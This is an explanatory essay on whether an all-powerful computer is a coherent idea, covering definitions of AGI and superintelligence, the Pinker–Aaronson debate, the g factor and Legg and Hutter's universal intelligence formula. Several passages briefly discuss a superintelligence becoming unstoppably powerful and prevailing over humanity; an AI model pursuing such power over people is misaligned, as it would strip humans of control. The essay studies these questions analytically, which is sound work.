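# Whether an all-powerful intelligent computer is a coherent idea, and why some computer scientists think it inevitable

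## What is meant by an all-powerful intelligent computer

An all-powerful intelligent computer is a hypothetical machine that outthinks people at everything and, in the boldest descriptions, can do anything. Computer scientists have written about machines roughly like this since the early 1960s, mostly under the names "ultraintelligent machine", "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence". These terms differ in meaning, and none of their usual definitions includes unlimited power. The claim that such a machine would be all-powerful needs a separate argument that its intelligence would let it achieve whatever goals it had.

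### Universal computers and computable problems

The idea of a machine that can do anything seems plausible partly because of a real mathematical result. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, following a fixed table of rules. A device with one table adds numbers, and a device with another sorts a list. Turing then showed that a single device could imitate any of the others step by step if the other device's table was written on its tape. Such a device is called a universal computer. Laptops and phones are universal in this sense, apart from their limited memory, so the same phone can play chess or fill in a tax return with only a change of software. A basic pocket calculator is not universal, because its maker fixed what it does.

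A universal computer can run any program, but it cannot solve every problem, because somebody still has to find the right program and for some problems none exists. A problem is computable if some step-by-step procedure solves every instance of it, given unlimited time and memory. Multiplying whole numbers is computable. So is perfect chess, since the game has finitely many positions and a machine could in principle work backwards from every possible ending, though there are far too many positions for any existing computer to finish. Other problems are not computable. The best known is to tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. No program can get this right in every case, even on an ideal computer with unlimited memory.

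### Ultraintelligent machines, AGI and superintelligence

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the first widely cited definition. An ultraintelligent machine, wrote Good in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The comparison is with individuals, one at a time, so a machine could pass the test and still discover less than humanity does by working together. It also covers intellectual activities only. (Designing machines is one of these, from which Good inferred an "intelligence explosion" of machines designing better machines.)

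Good had a physical machine in mind, which would probably contain a vast artificial neural network, perhaps with tiny radio transmitters for connections. Good guessed that each artificial neuron would cost ten dollars. Good also used theological language from the start. The same paper expected people to build "the deus ex machina" in their own image, and Good thought it would be the last invention they would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

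AGI began as a reaction against narrow AI research. The computer scientist Pei Wang writes in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, updated 2026) that the field set out to build thinking machines, but in the 1970s and 1980s the mainstream gradually turned to programs that each did one job. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on how to return to the older aim. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would cause trouble. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" instead. Goertzel liked the echo of the g factor, the statistical factor that captures how people's scores on different mental tests rise and fall together. He was less happy with the word "general", because every real system is better at some kinds of problem than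 at others, but the name stuck. Around 40 researchers met for a first workshop in 2006, and the field has held its own conferences since 2008.

Goertzel learned only later that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper on future arms races. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take a person's place in nearly any industrial or military operation. They did not have to be conscious. The definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book, which Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) quote in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, instead requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was built.

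Other definitions followed, each with its own yardstick. OpenAI's charter, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, speaks of autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, has described a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", in words that Science Friday quotes in *What is AGI*. A group of more than 30 authors takes a well-educated adult as the yardstick and asks for an AI at least as versatile and as skilled in its thinking, as one of them, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, reports in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*

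These definitions all require breadth, meaning that an AGI can do, or can learn to do, the broad range of cognitive tasks that people can. They differ over which people and which tasks, and over whether the test is performing or learning. Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on these differences. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many tasks. It compared evidence published in 2024 and 2025 with five families of definition. Only the performance-based family supported the claim. Three others did not, including the definitions based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. The claim could not be judged under the economic family without evidence that AI was actually replacing labour. The exact tally deserves little weight because one person chose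 the definitions and did all the scoring. The basic point doesn't depend on the scores, since a system can do well on a list of tasks and still learn new ones slowly.

Superintelligence is a more demanding standard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), defined it as a mind that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field". Social skills, wisdom and creativity in science all count among these fields. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the word with much the same definition. This definition doesn't specify the hardware, so a network of computers or cultured brain tissue could qualify. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would not, because it excelled only at chess. Corporations and the scientific community would not qualify either. They achieve what no individual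 can, but Bostrom thought them too loosely integrated to count as intellects, and worse than a single person at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation.

### General, superhuman, all-powerful

In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), the science journalist George Musser distinguishes how many things a machine can do from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word across vast amounts of text) were general, though barely articulate. By the same reasoning, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived when machines began to have language.

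*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems on a grid of performance and generality. As summarised in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the performance levels are Emerging, Competent (at least as good as the median skilled adult), Expert (the 90th percentile), Virtuoso (the 99th) and Superhuman (better than every human). AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a narrow system at the Virtuoso level, while the language models of around 2024 are general systems at the Emerging level. A superintelligence would be both general and Superhuman.

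In ordinary use, people treat the two dimensions as one. Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or else something like having a soul. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the US Marine Corps University's website, treats the terms as synonyms for an intellect that greatly exceeds people in every useful domain. The confusion is understandable. Gubrud pointed out in 1997 that a machine with merely human intelligence would never tire, would have direct access to fast calculation, and could be copied without first needing twenty years of education, so matching people probably means surpassing them. That may well be right, but it is a prediction about what an AGI would soon lead to, and a person can accept that a machine is general while doubting that it is, or will become, superhuman.

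Some people also stretch "general" to mean something close to "all-powerful". Wang lists four readings of the G in AGI. Critics have used the first, "can solve all problems", against the field, but no AGI researcher has proposed it as a goal. Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that they meant a system with the potential to solve any problem in any domain "given proper experience". Another reading requires the system to be able to solve every problem that humans can solve. A more ambitious one requires it to be able to solve every computable problem. This fits AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that nobody can run because it is uncomputable. The last requires only that the system be able to try any problem it can represent, even if it fails.

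Power, unlike breadth or skill, is the ability to bring about outcomes. It depends on materials, access, time and who is resisting. A chess program that no human can beat still cannot stop its owner from switching off the computer. Bostrom writes that a superintelligence "may become unstoppably powerful", since it would outthink its opponents and could invent new technologies, including weapons probably capable of disarming a nuclear power. Whether great intelligence would lead to great power is an empirical question that the definition of superintelligence does not settle.

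"All-powerful" can be read strictly or relatively. Strictly, an all-powerful being can bring about anything at all or, more modestly, anything logically possible. Philosophers of religion have long known that the first version is problematic, because such a being either cannot make a stone too heavy for it to lift or cannot lift that stone. Many of them adopt the second version instead, arguing that being unable to draw a square circle is no weakness. This does not help much with a computer, because a computer is a physical object. Sending a signal faster than light involves no contradiction, but physics as we know it forbids it.

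On the relative reading, an all-powerful machine is one that could prevail over all of humanity combined, within the limits of logic and physics. This is the reading that gives "unstoppably powerful" a sensible meaning, and it is probably what most people who worry about the prospect have in mind. Such a machine would need more than superintelligence, since outperforming the best individual brains is not the same as defeating eight billion people with their armies, institutions and tools. Whether a machine qualifies also depends on its opposition. A machine that could overpower the humanity of 1997 might fail against a humanity whose own machines are nearly as good. Gubrud mocked Pentagon planners for picturing an American military with "unrivaled technological omnipotence", because this assumes that the enemy stands still while one side races ahead. The Marine Corps University essay imagines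 two AGI systems, "digital superbeings", that destroy each other in a war. Each might have been all-powerful relative to humanity, but neither was all-powerful in the strict sense, since it failed to defeat the other and survive.

### Coherence, physical possibility and inevitability

Three questions can now be kept apart. Is the idea coherent? Is the machine physically realisable? Is it inevitable?

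An idea is coherent if it contains no contradiction and is clear enough that people could recognise an instance. The idea of a married bachelor is incoherent because it contradicts itself. Doubts about artificial general intelligence (AGI) mostly concern clarity. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reported that AI researchers hotly dispute whether the term "means anything coherent at all". OpenAI has described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, questioned that description in comments to Information Age: "Which humans? Smarter at what?" Rival definitions do not by themselves make an idea incoherent, though. Each definition may be clear, in which case the word is ambiguous and writers can resolve the ambiguity by saying which definition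 they mean.

A machine is physically realisable if the laws of nature permit it, whether or not anyone can or will build it. A perpetual-motion machine is easy to describe and involves no apparent logical contradiction, but thermodynamics rules it out. Calling a machine inevitable is a stronger claim than calling it physically realisable. Physics permits a bridge across the Atlantic, for example, but one may never be built. "Inevitable" can also mean either that something will happen whatever people choose, or only that it will happen if research continues. Someone who holds the second, weaker view can consistently campaign to stop the research.

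If the idea of an all-powerful computer is incoherent, the machine is physically impossible, and if it is physically impossible, it cannot be inevitable. But the idea could be coherent without the machine being possible, and the machine could be possible without being inevitable. The answers can also depend on which kind of machine is meant. An argument against strict omnipotence may not apply to a superintelligence, and evidence that machines are becoming more general does not show that one of them could overpower humanity.

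These distinctions became more urgent on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide; other experts disagreed. Two weeks later, Musser interpreted the company as suggesting that AGI had arrived or was imminent, and wrote that a term once confined to technical papers had guided trillions of dollars of investment while its meaning shifted. Information Age reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had shortly before called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said that people at the company talk much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence".

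## Philosophical objections: does "general intelligence" name one thing?

Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that general intelligence is a single property. They argue that people, animals and machines have many separate abilities, and that "general intelligence" is a label for a collection that somebody has put together. If they are right, the rival definitions of AGI do not describe the same property, and it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to have vastly more general intelligence than a person.

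*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls the two sides intelligence realism and intelligence pluralism. Realists hold that intelligence is a single capacity, that science can discover what it is, and that researchers can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists deny all three claims. Few AI researchers state which view they hold, but their view affects how they interpret evidence. When larger models improve on many tests at once, a realist sees progress toward general intelligence, while a pluralist sees better scores on those particular tests.

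### Pinker's objection and Aaronson's Einstein

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, and Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, argued the point in public in June 2022. They had been discussing whether bigger models like GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, would amount to AGI. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) contains Pinker's essay, Aaronson's reply and Pinker's answer.

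Pinker thought the question ill-conceived because he considered the concept of general intelligence "meaningless". He found most descriptions of AGI either circular, such as "smarter than humans in every way", which leaves "smarter" undefined, or mystical, crediting a machine with the power to solve any problem. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy is intelligent if the team wants to win and stupid if it wants to lose, and it can be smart under professional rules but stupid under college rules. Goals are neither intelligent nor unintelligent, so something outside the system has to supply them, and no physical system can foresee everything about the world it inhabits. Pinker concluded that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and that the future holds "just better and better gadgets"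 rather than an omnipotent superintelligence.

The argument's premises are sensible, but they don't support its whole conclusion. Although a strategy is good only relative to a goal, it doesn't follow that each goal needs its own kind of intelligence. Someone who understands basketball well can work out how to win, how to lose on purpose and how to adjust to new rules. We can find out how many goals one mechanism can serve by studying mechanisms.

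Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence or superintelligence. As an example, he described a machine that responds to any situation as Albert Einstein would, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics that Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later, since Einstein took about ten years to get from one to the other. If thinking is a form of computation, such a machine is possible in principle, because it could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Aaronson then added sped-up versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, all able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. He thought most people would call that superintelligent, so whether anyone can build it is an engineering question, though the answer might be "not for millennia".

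Pinker replied that speed is not the same as intelligence. He argued that Einstein was a poor guide to quantum physics and believed only a world government could save mankind, and that nobody would be impressed by a machine that produced such opinions in seconds. He added that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster would barely help. Faster thinking also wouldn't shorten experiments, as other sceptics have argued.

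Aaronson answered the point about search in the comments, and his answer seems right. His machine simulates Einstein, so it has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through the space of theories as well as greater speed. The remark about politics is a stronger objection. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires outperforming the best people in practically every field, which one fast Einstein would not do, though a large team of fast geniuses would come much closer. The thought experiment therefore gives a recognisable case of superhuman thinking, but it does not settle whether intelligence is one thing, because Aaronson deliberately copied whole people and never had to say what made them clever.

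### The g factor

Sarah Constantin, a writer and friend of Aaronson, took a different approach. Pinker had long defended the g factor, which looks very much like a scientific measure of general intelligence. To find it, psychologists give many people a varied set of tests, such as vocabulary, memory for digits and pattern puzzles. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, then finds the single weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation among people. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the standard model of human abilities as a hierarchy with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those.

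Aaronson relayed Constantin's argument to Pinker in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, the July 2022 sequel. The g factor accounts for a large share of the variation in test scores and correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the cortex, so it may measure something that would still make sense well beyond the highest human level, even if not all the way to "godlike infinity".

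Pinker accepted g as a measure of differences among people, but called it "completely irrelevant" to AI and wrote that asking for the IQ of GPT-3 "makes no sense". He compared g to the overall rating that a consumer magazine gives a car. Cars with powerful engines tend to have good sound systems as well, so a single rating is useful to buyers, but it doesn't explain how an engine works, and extrapolating it to a "supervehicle" is fantasy. He also argued that if superintelligence meant very high IQ scores, it arrived in the 1970s, when simple programs could already beat people at recalling strings of digits and at several other parts of an IQ test. Those programs were no help in driving a car or curing cancer.

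His view has some mathematical support. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed early in the twentieth century that test scores can rise and fall together without any single capacity behind them. Suppose the mind has 100 independent, equally important components, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Any two tests will then share 36 components on average, and their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. Principal component analysis would find a strong general factor even though this hypothetical mind has 100 separate components. This doesn't prove that human g arises this way. Oldenburg and colleagues note that it is still disputed whether g reflects a real capacity or is only a useful statistical construct.

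Researchers have since looked for a g factor among AI models, treating the models as test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. David Krakauer did so in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), using 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. An updated version of *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) summarises the results. Up to early 2024, a single factor accounted for as much as 92% of the variation in scores. The share then fell to roughly 64% as models specialised for reasoning appeared, and higher scores on reasoning benchmarks began to come with lower scores on benchmarks for carrying out tasks.

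The question that Pinker thought senseless has a statistical answer of sorts, but it probably reveals less than it seems to. Newer models are usually built with more computing power and data than older ones, which would raise all their scores together. Tests of children aged five to fifteen would similarly produce a strong general factor, because older children are better at nearly everything. The later fall fits the pluralist view, but the factor still accounts for most of the variation, which is hardly a sign that the abilities are unrelated.

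Constantin's suggestion works best for minds like ours. If g reflects something like the overall efficiency of a human brain, then a brain somewhat more efficient than any so far might well do better at all kinds of tasks. Machines don't share that design, so correlations between people's abilities are weak evidence of which abilities will go together in machines.

### Superpowers and square circles

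Pinker then compared "superintelligence" to "superpower". Anyone can define a superpower as flight, X-ray vision, superhuman strength and so on, and would recognise Superman on meeting him. It doesn't follow that some advanced physiology produces all these abilities together, or that people could develop it by taking enough steroids, which increase strength and speed. Machines do fly and see X-rays, but they use a different technology for each.

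Aaronson replied that Pinker had changed his claim. By "coherent" Aaronson meant roughly "we could recognize it if we saw it". A perpetual-motion machine passes this test, unlike a square circle. If people could recognise a superintelligence, the remaining dispute is whether one is physically possible, and Aaronson saw no reason to think that evolution had brought the human brain near the limit.

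Pinker objected to the test itself, arguing that he could also claim to recognise a square circle, since it would have four equal perpendicular sides and all its points would be the same distance from the centre. This is a fair objection to using recognition alone, so a sensible test of coherence also requires that the idea contain no contradiction. Superintelligence passes both parts, because no one in the exchange derived a contradiction from it and Pinker granted that people could define and recognise it.

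Pinker explained that by "incoherent" he meant that superintelligence "corresponds to no single actual phenomenon in the world". His objection is that the word groups together things that have no common cause, which is different from saying that the idea is contradictory or physically impossible.

Aaronson answered by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who is told of a future device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books, keeping a calendar, ordering food and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic might reasonably ask why anyone would bundle such different abilities together, as if one superpower could explain them all. The sceptic would have been right that each task was very hard, but that didn't mean the device made no sense.

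The analogy is a good one, though it partly supports Pinker's view. Universal computation underlies everything a phone can do, but programmers still had to write the music player and the calendar separately, so in a way the phone is a box of Pinker's gadgets. The example shows that one machine can hold many unrelated abilities. That is enough to make sense of a machine that outthinks people at everything, because it could in principle contain a separate superhuman program for each task, with no single capacity behind them. Such a machine would struggle only with tasks nobody had prepared it for, which would require some general ability to learn.

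### Driverless cars since 2022

In the same exchange, Pinker warned that people forget how hard "everything" is. Engineers in the 1960s predicted nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which are physically possible but would be formidably difficult to make and of doubtful benefit. His main example was driving, where the goal is simple and the car can move in only a few ways. Companies had invested enormous sums, yet AI that surpassed human drivers still appeared to be "years if not decades away". Aaronson thought the best prototypes, such as those of Alphabet's Waymo, were already almost as safe as human drivers, at least for a taxi service in a city the company had mapped in detail. He expected regulation and public fear to slow them down.

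Waymo now runs roughly the service that Aaronson described. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports that it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, which brought its driverless service to 14 cities. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Nearly half the miles were driven without a passenger. The cars still work within set areas, which the company enlarges gradually. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, describes one expansion in October.

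"Decades" was therefore too pessimistic for a city taxi service, and "years" was about right. Ride counts don't show that the cars drive better than people, let alone on any road. The success also doesn't refute Pinker's main argument, because it came from engineering aimed at driving, which is how he said progress would happen. In June 2022 he also wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show that it could. That remark has held up less well, because people now routinely use GPT-3's successors for both, as well as for programming and mathematics. A single model does all of these, which doesn't look much like a separate gadget for each goal.

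The wider argument went on, increasingly about danger. In September 2026, Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, granted that AI has real dangers but suggested that "doomerism" might be counterproductive. The blogger Scott Alexander, who had taken part in the 2022 discussions, sent a combative reply, Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker took up intelligence again in November, alongside consciousness and altruism, in an essay for the magazine Quillette, Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

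### Many dimensions and no ladder

Pinker objected mainly to mechanisms, but others object to the idea of a single scale of intelligence. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his blog The Technium in 2017, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. Science has no single measure that could rank a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot and a horse by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less intelligent in other ways. Kelly thought the ladder of intelligence was as mythical as the old ladder of evolution, which placed fish, reptiles and mammals on successive rungs toward humanity even though every species alive today has been evolving for equally long.

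Like the computer scientist Yann LeCun, Kelly also denied that human minds are general-purpose, and he predicted that no machine would have a general-purpose mind either. He argued that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. He concluded that machines will exceed people in many dimensions, but that "no one entity will do all we do better".

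This prediction is hard to reconcile with the claim that "smarter than humans" has no meaning. The idea that one entity will do everything better than we do can be false only if it means something. The argument from trade-offs is also weaker than it looks. A trade-off means that a generalist loses to a specialist with the same resources. A smartphone takes worse pictures than the best camera of its day, but much better ones than a cheap camera from thirty years earlier. A general machine would only have to beat people, whose brains run on about twenty watts, and it could do that even if it lost to specialised machines at every task.

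Pluralists can go further than Kelly and deny that different minds face the same tasks. Oldenburg and colleagues discuss desert ants, which find their way home by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked. The method suits a featureless desert but would fail badly in a forest. A realist replies that ants and people have different solutions to one problem, planning a route under uncertainty. The pluralist answers that this "one problem" exists only in the mind of the person analysing it. But if every creature is intelligent on its own terms, then any species that has survived counts as intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

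In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against the linear model of intelligence, the assumption that all minds can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. Predictions of an intelligence explosion often rely on this model, since a graph of intelligence rising exponentially requires a quantity on the vertical axis.

In the usual version of this model, AI progresses from narrow to human-level to superhuman. Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise three objections to using human level as the middle stage. It shifts, because people stop treating a task such as chess as a mark of intelligence once a machine masters it. It is vague, because nobody knows how to weigh different mixtures of strengths and weaknesses. It is also arguably unprincipled. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, so it is unclear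 why humans should be the standard. Humans are good at learning languages but bad at abstract logic, and their plans fail almost immediately in the deep sea or interstellar space.

These faults would matter less if there were a real, unified capacity underneath, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is. Seeing objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but there is no obvious reason to put it on the same scale as solving verbal puzzles. Yet leaving vision out would ignore much of what people's minds do. They accept that general intelligence exists in a looser sense, as the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of surroundings. This ability comes in degrees, but along an enormous number of dimensions, and any way of weighting them would be arbitrary. If one model of intelligence gives a score of 3.56, another equally plausible model will give a very different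 number.

In their view, AI is "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and surprisingly bad at others. If so, enthusiasts can't assume that a machine with a high IQ score has the other abilities that usually come with such a score in people. Sceptics can't conclude that a machine is stupid overall because it makes a ridiculous mistake, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't show that people are stupid.

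### How far the objection reaches

To see what the problem of weighting does and does not undermine, suppose three systems take tests on three tasks, each marked out of 10.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Total with equal weights | Total with task 3 doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 7 | 19 | 26 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 40 |

With equal weights, A beats B by 20 to 19. If the third task counts double, B wins by 26 to 22. B leads whenever the third task counts more than 1.2 times as much as each of the others, and the scores give no basis for choosing the weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe this situation. The question of whether A or B is more intelligent overall has no definite answer.

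C, however, wins whatever positive weights the judges give the tasks. If the three weights are w₁, w₂ and w₃, C leads A by w₁ + w₂ + 8w₃ and B by 4w₁ + 4w₂ + 3w₃, and both sums are positive whenever the weights are. C would win even if marks on different tasks weren't comparable, because it comes first on each task separately. Without such a clear winner, the marks have to be combined, and to add a chess rating to an exam percentage, someone must first decide how many rating points a percentage point is worth. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* draws attention to a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya showing that some plausible-looking rules for combining different types of scale are inconsistent with one another.

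Everyday language handles such cases without much trouble. *Multidimensional Adjectives* (D'Ambrosio and Hedden, 2023) discusses the word "healthier". If Bill has stronger muscles and bones than Suzy but a weaker heart, it may be indeterminate which of them is healthier, because there are several acceptable ways to combine these factors. People don't conclude from this that "healthier" is meaningless. When one person is in better shape in every respect, all the acceptable ways of combining the factors rank that person as healthier.

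So the objection that intelligence has many dimensions rules out a single scale of intelligence, but not a machine that is better than people at every task. It also does little to undermine Bostrom's slightly weaker standard, "practically every field". A system D that scores 10, 10 and 6 would lose to B on the third task, but B would come out ahead overall only if that task counted for more than eight times as much as each of the others, a weighting few people would insist on.

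*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) made a similar point as an April Fools' joke, by claiming to prove that no machine can ever be larger than a human. It argued that "human-level largeness" might refer to height, weight, volume or something more complicated, so any future machine will surely be larger on some measures and smaller on others. Yet a cargo ship is clearly larger than a person. The joke shows that a quality can be measured in several ways and one thing can still have more of it overall, but it can't show that this is true of intelligence. Height, width and weight tend to increase together in large objects, and the pluralists dispute whether abilities do so in machines.

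The phrase "every task" also needs a limit. C came first on three tasks, but a fourth might reveal a weakness. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that no finite entity could achieve all possible goals in all possible environments. The claim is clear only for a stated range of tasks, such as the intellectual work that people now do. Even within that range, Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it unlikely that a machine will ever beat us at virtually everything, because minds with different designs will probably keep different strengths. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran similarly predicts, in comments on AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, that even very skilled AI systems will go on doing some things that look incredibly dumb and really are bad for them. These forecasts about which machines people will build may prove correct, but they are not reasons to call the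 idea incoherent.

Power may require less than C. AGI Friday observes that chimpanzees may be better than people at a few mental tasks, but that this does them little good. People can irrigate deserts and engineer diseases, and chimpanzees survive because people let them. A machine with A's lopsided scores could likewise prevail over humanity if the first two tasks decided the contest. Easwaran agrees that uneven abilities don't remove the danger, but expects it to look weirder than a machine smoothly solving every problem.

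### An essentially contested concept

A last objection concerns values. In the table, counting the third task double expresses a view about what matters, and no measurement of the three systems can show that the view is right. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in the 1950s that some concepts, such as art and democracy, are "essentially contested", meaning that competent speakers dispute them endlessly because applying the word is a form of praise as well as description. Two people can agree on every fact about a country's elections, courts and newspapers and still disagree about how democratic it is.

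Aguilera Briones applies this idea to "intelligence" and "AGI". Calling something intelligent is usually a compliment. The concept has many parts, new cases lead people to revise it, and the rival parties know they are in a dispute and use it to their advantage. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* leaves undecided whether the concept meets all of Gallie's conditions. The doubtful condition is that the parties share an exemplar, a model case from which they all start. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but even that is in dispute if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that humans have no special claim to be the standard.

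*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) goes further and traces the lack of an agreed definition of AGI to conflicting values. It argues that political and ethical values should shape what people count as intelligence, and that better science therefore won't produce a shared definition.

This is plausible for the word on its own. It would explain why people who broadly agree about what a system can do keep arguing over whether it is AGI, and it suggests that stronger systems won't end the argument. The disagreement matters less once somebody specifies the tasks and which people the machine must outperform. Democracy may be a contested concept too, but Norway is more democratic than North Korea on any serious understanding of it. Similarly, a machine that did all of a long list of intellectual jobs better than any person would be remarkable whether or not everyone agreed to call it intelligent.

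## Attempts to define general intelligence mathematically

The table in the last section had no correct set of weights. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "AGI", and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a set covering every possible task. They wanted a single score for the intelligence of anything that acts, from a fly to a computer program, without taking people as the standard.

Legg and Hutter began *Universal Intelligence* (2007) by surveying how psychologists and AI researchers had defined intelligence. Legg and Veness, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), put the number of definitions at about 70. Nearly all describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. Many mention success, which implies a goal, but they seldom specify the goal. Many also emphasise learning, which an individual would not need if it already knew everything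 about its surroundings. Legg and Hutter condensed these features into a definition in which intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

Legg and Hutter's definition is close to Pinker's, but it adds up an agent's results across all goals and environments instead of treating each as calling for a separate intelligence, as Pinker did.

Legg and Hutter's definition measures intelligence only by an agent's results, regardless of how much computing power it uses. Under this definition, a machine that looked up every answer in an impossibly large table would be intelligent if it did well enough. Wang instead defines intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter reply that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person merely because its brain was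 smaller.

### Agents, environments and rewards

In the formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. The definition uses rewards instead of instructions because it has to cover agents that don't understand language, which is also why people train dogs with treats.

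Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game. Somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they land the player guesses how many will be heads. A player who guesses correctly keeps both coins. The player is the agent and the guess is its action. Everything else is the environment, which shows how the coins landed (the observation) and pays one dollar or nothing (the reward).

With two fair coins, the chances of zero, one and two heads are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. An agent that always guesses one head wins 50 cents a round on average, while an agent that guesses at random wins about 33 cents. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in only 32%, so an agent that notices the bias and switches to guessing two will earn twice as much as one that keeps guessing one. The fair and biased games are different environments, and an intelligent agent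 should do well in both without knowing in advance which it is playing.

The timing of rewards also matters. One agent might quickly find a way to earn 0.9 a round, while another earns 0.2 a round during 80 rounds of experimenting and 1 a round after that. The first leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a deadline by admitting only environments whose rewards can never total more than 1, which makes the timing of rewards part of each environment. The coin game qualifies if its prizes shrink, for example from half a dollar in the first round to a quarter in the second and so on. An agent that always guesses one can then expect a total of 0.5 from fair coins.

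### The formula

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ stands for an environment, and Σ means we add up the expression for every environment in the set E. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, such as the 0.5 in the coin game. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight.

E contains every computable environment that stays within the limit on rewards. An environment is computable if a program could calculate the probabilities of its observations and rewards. It can still involve chance, since a program can calculate that a fair coin has a one-half probability of landing heads even though it can't predict the toss. Legg and Hutter note that the known laws of physics are all computable, so the set should include good simulations of any situation an agent might face in the real world.

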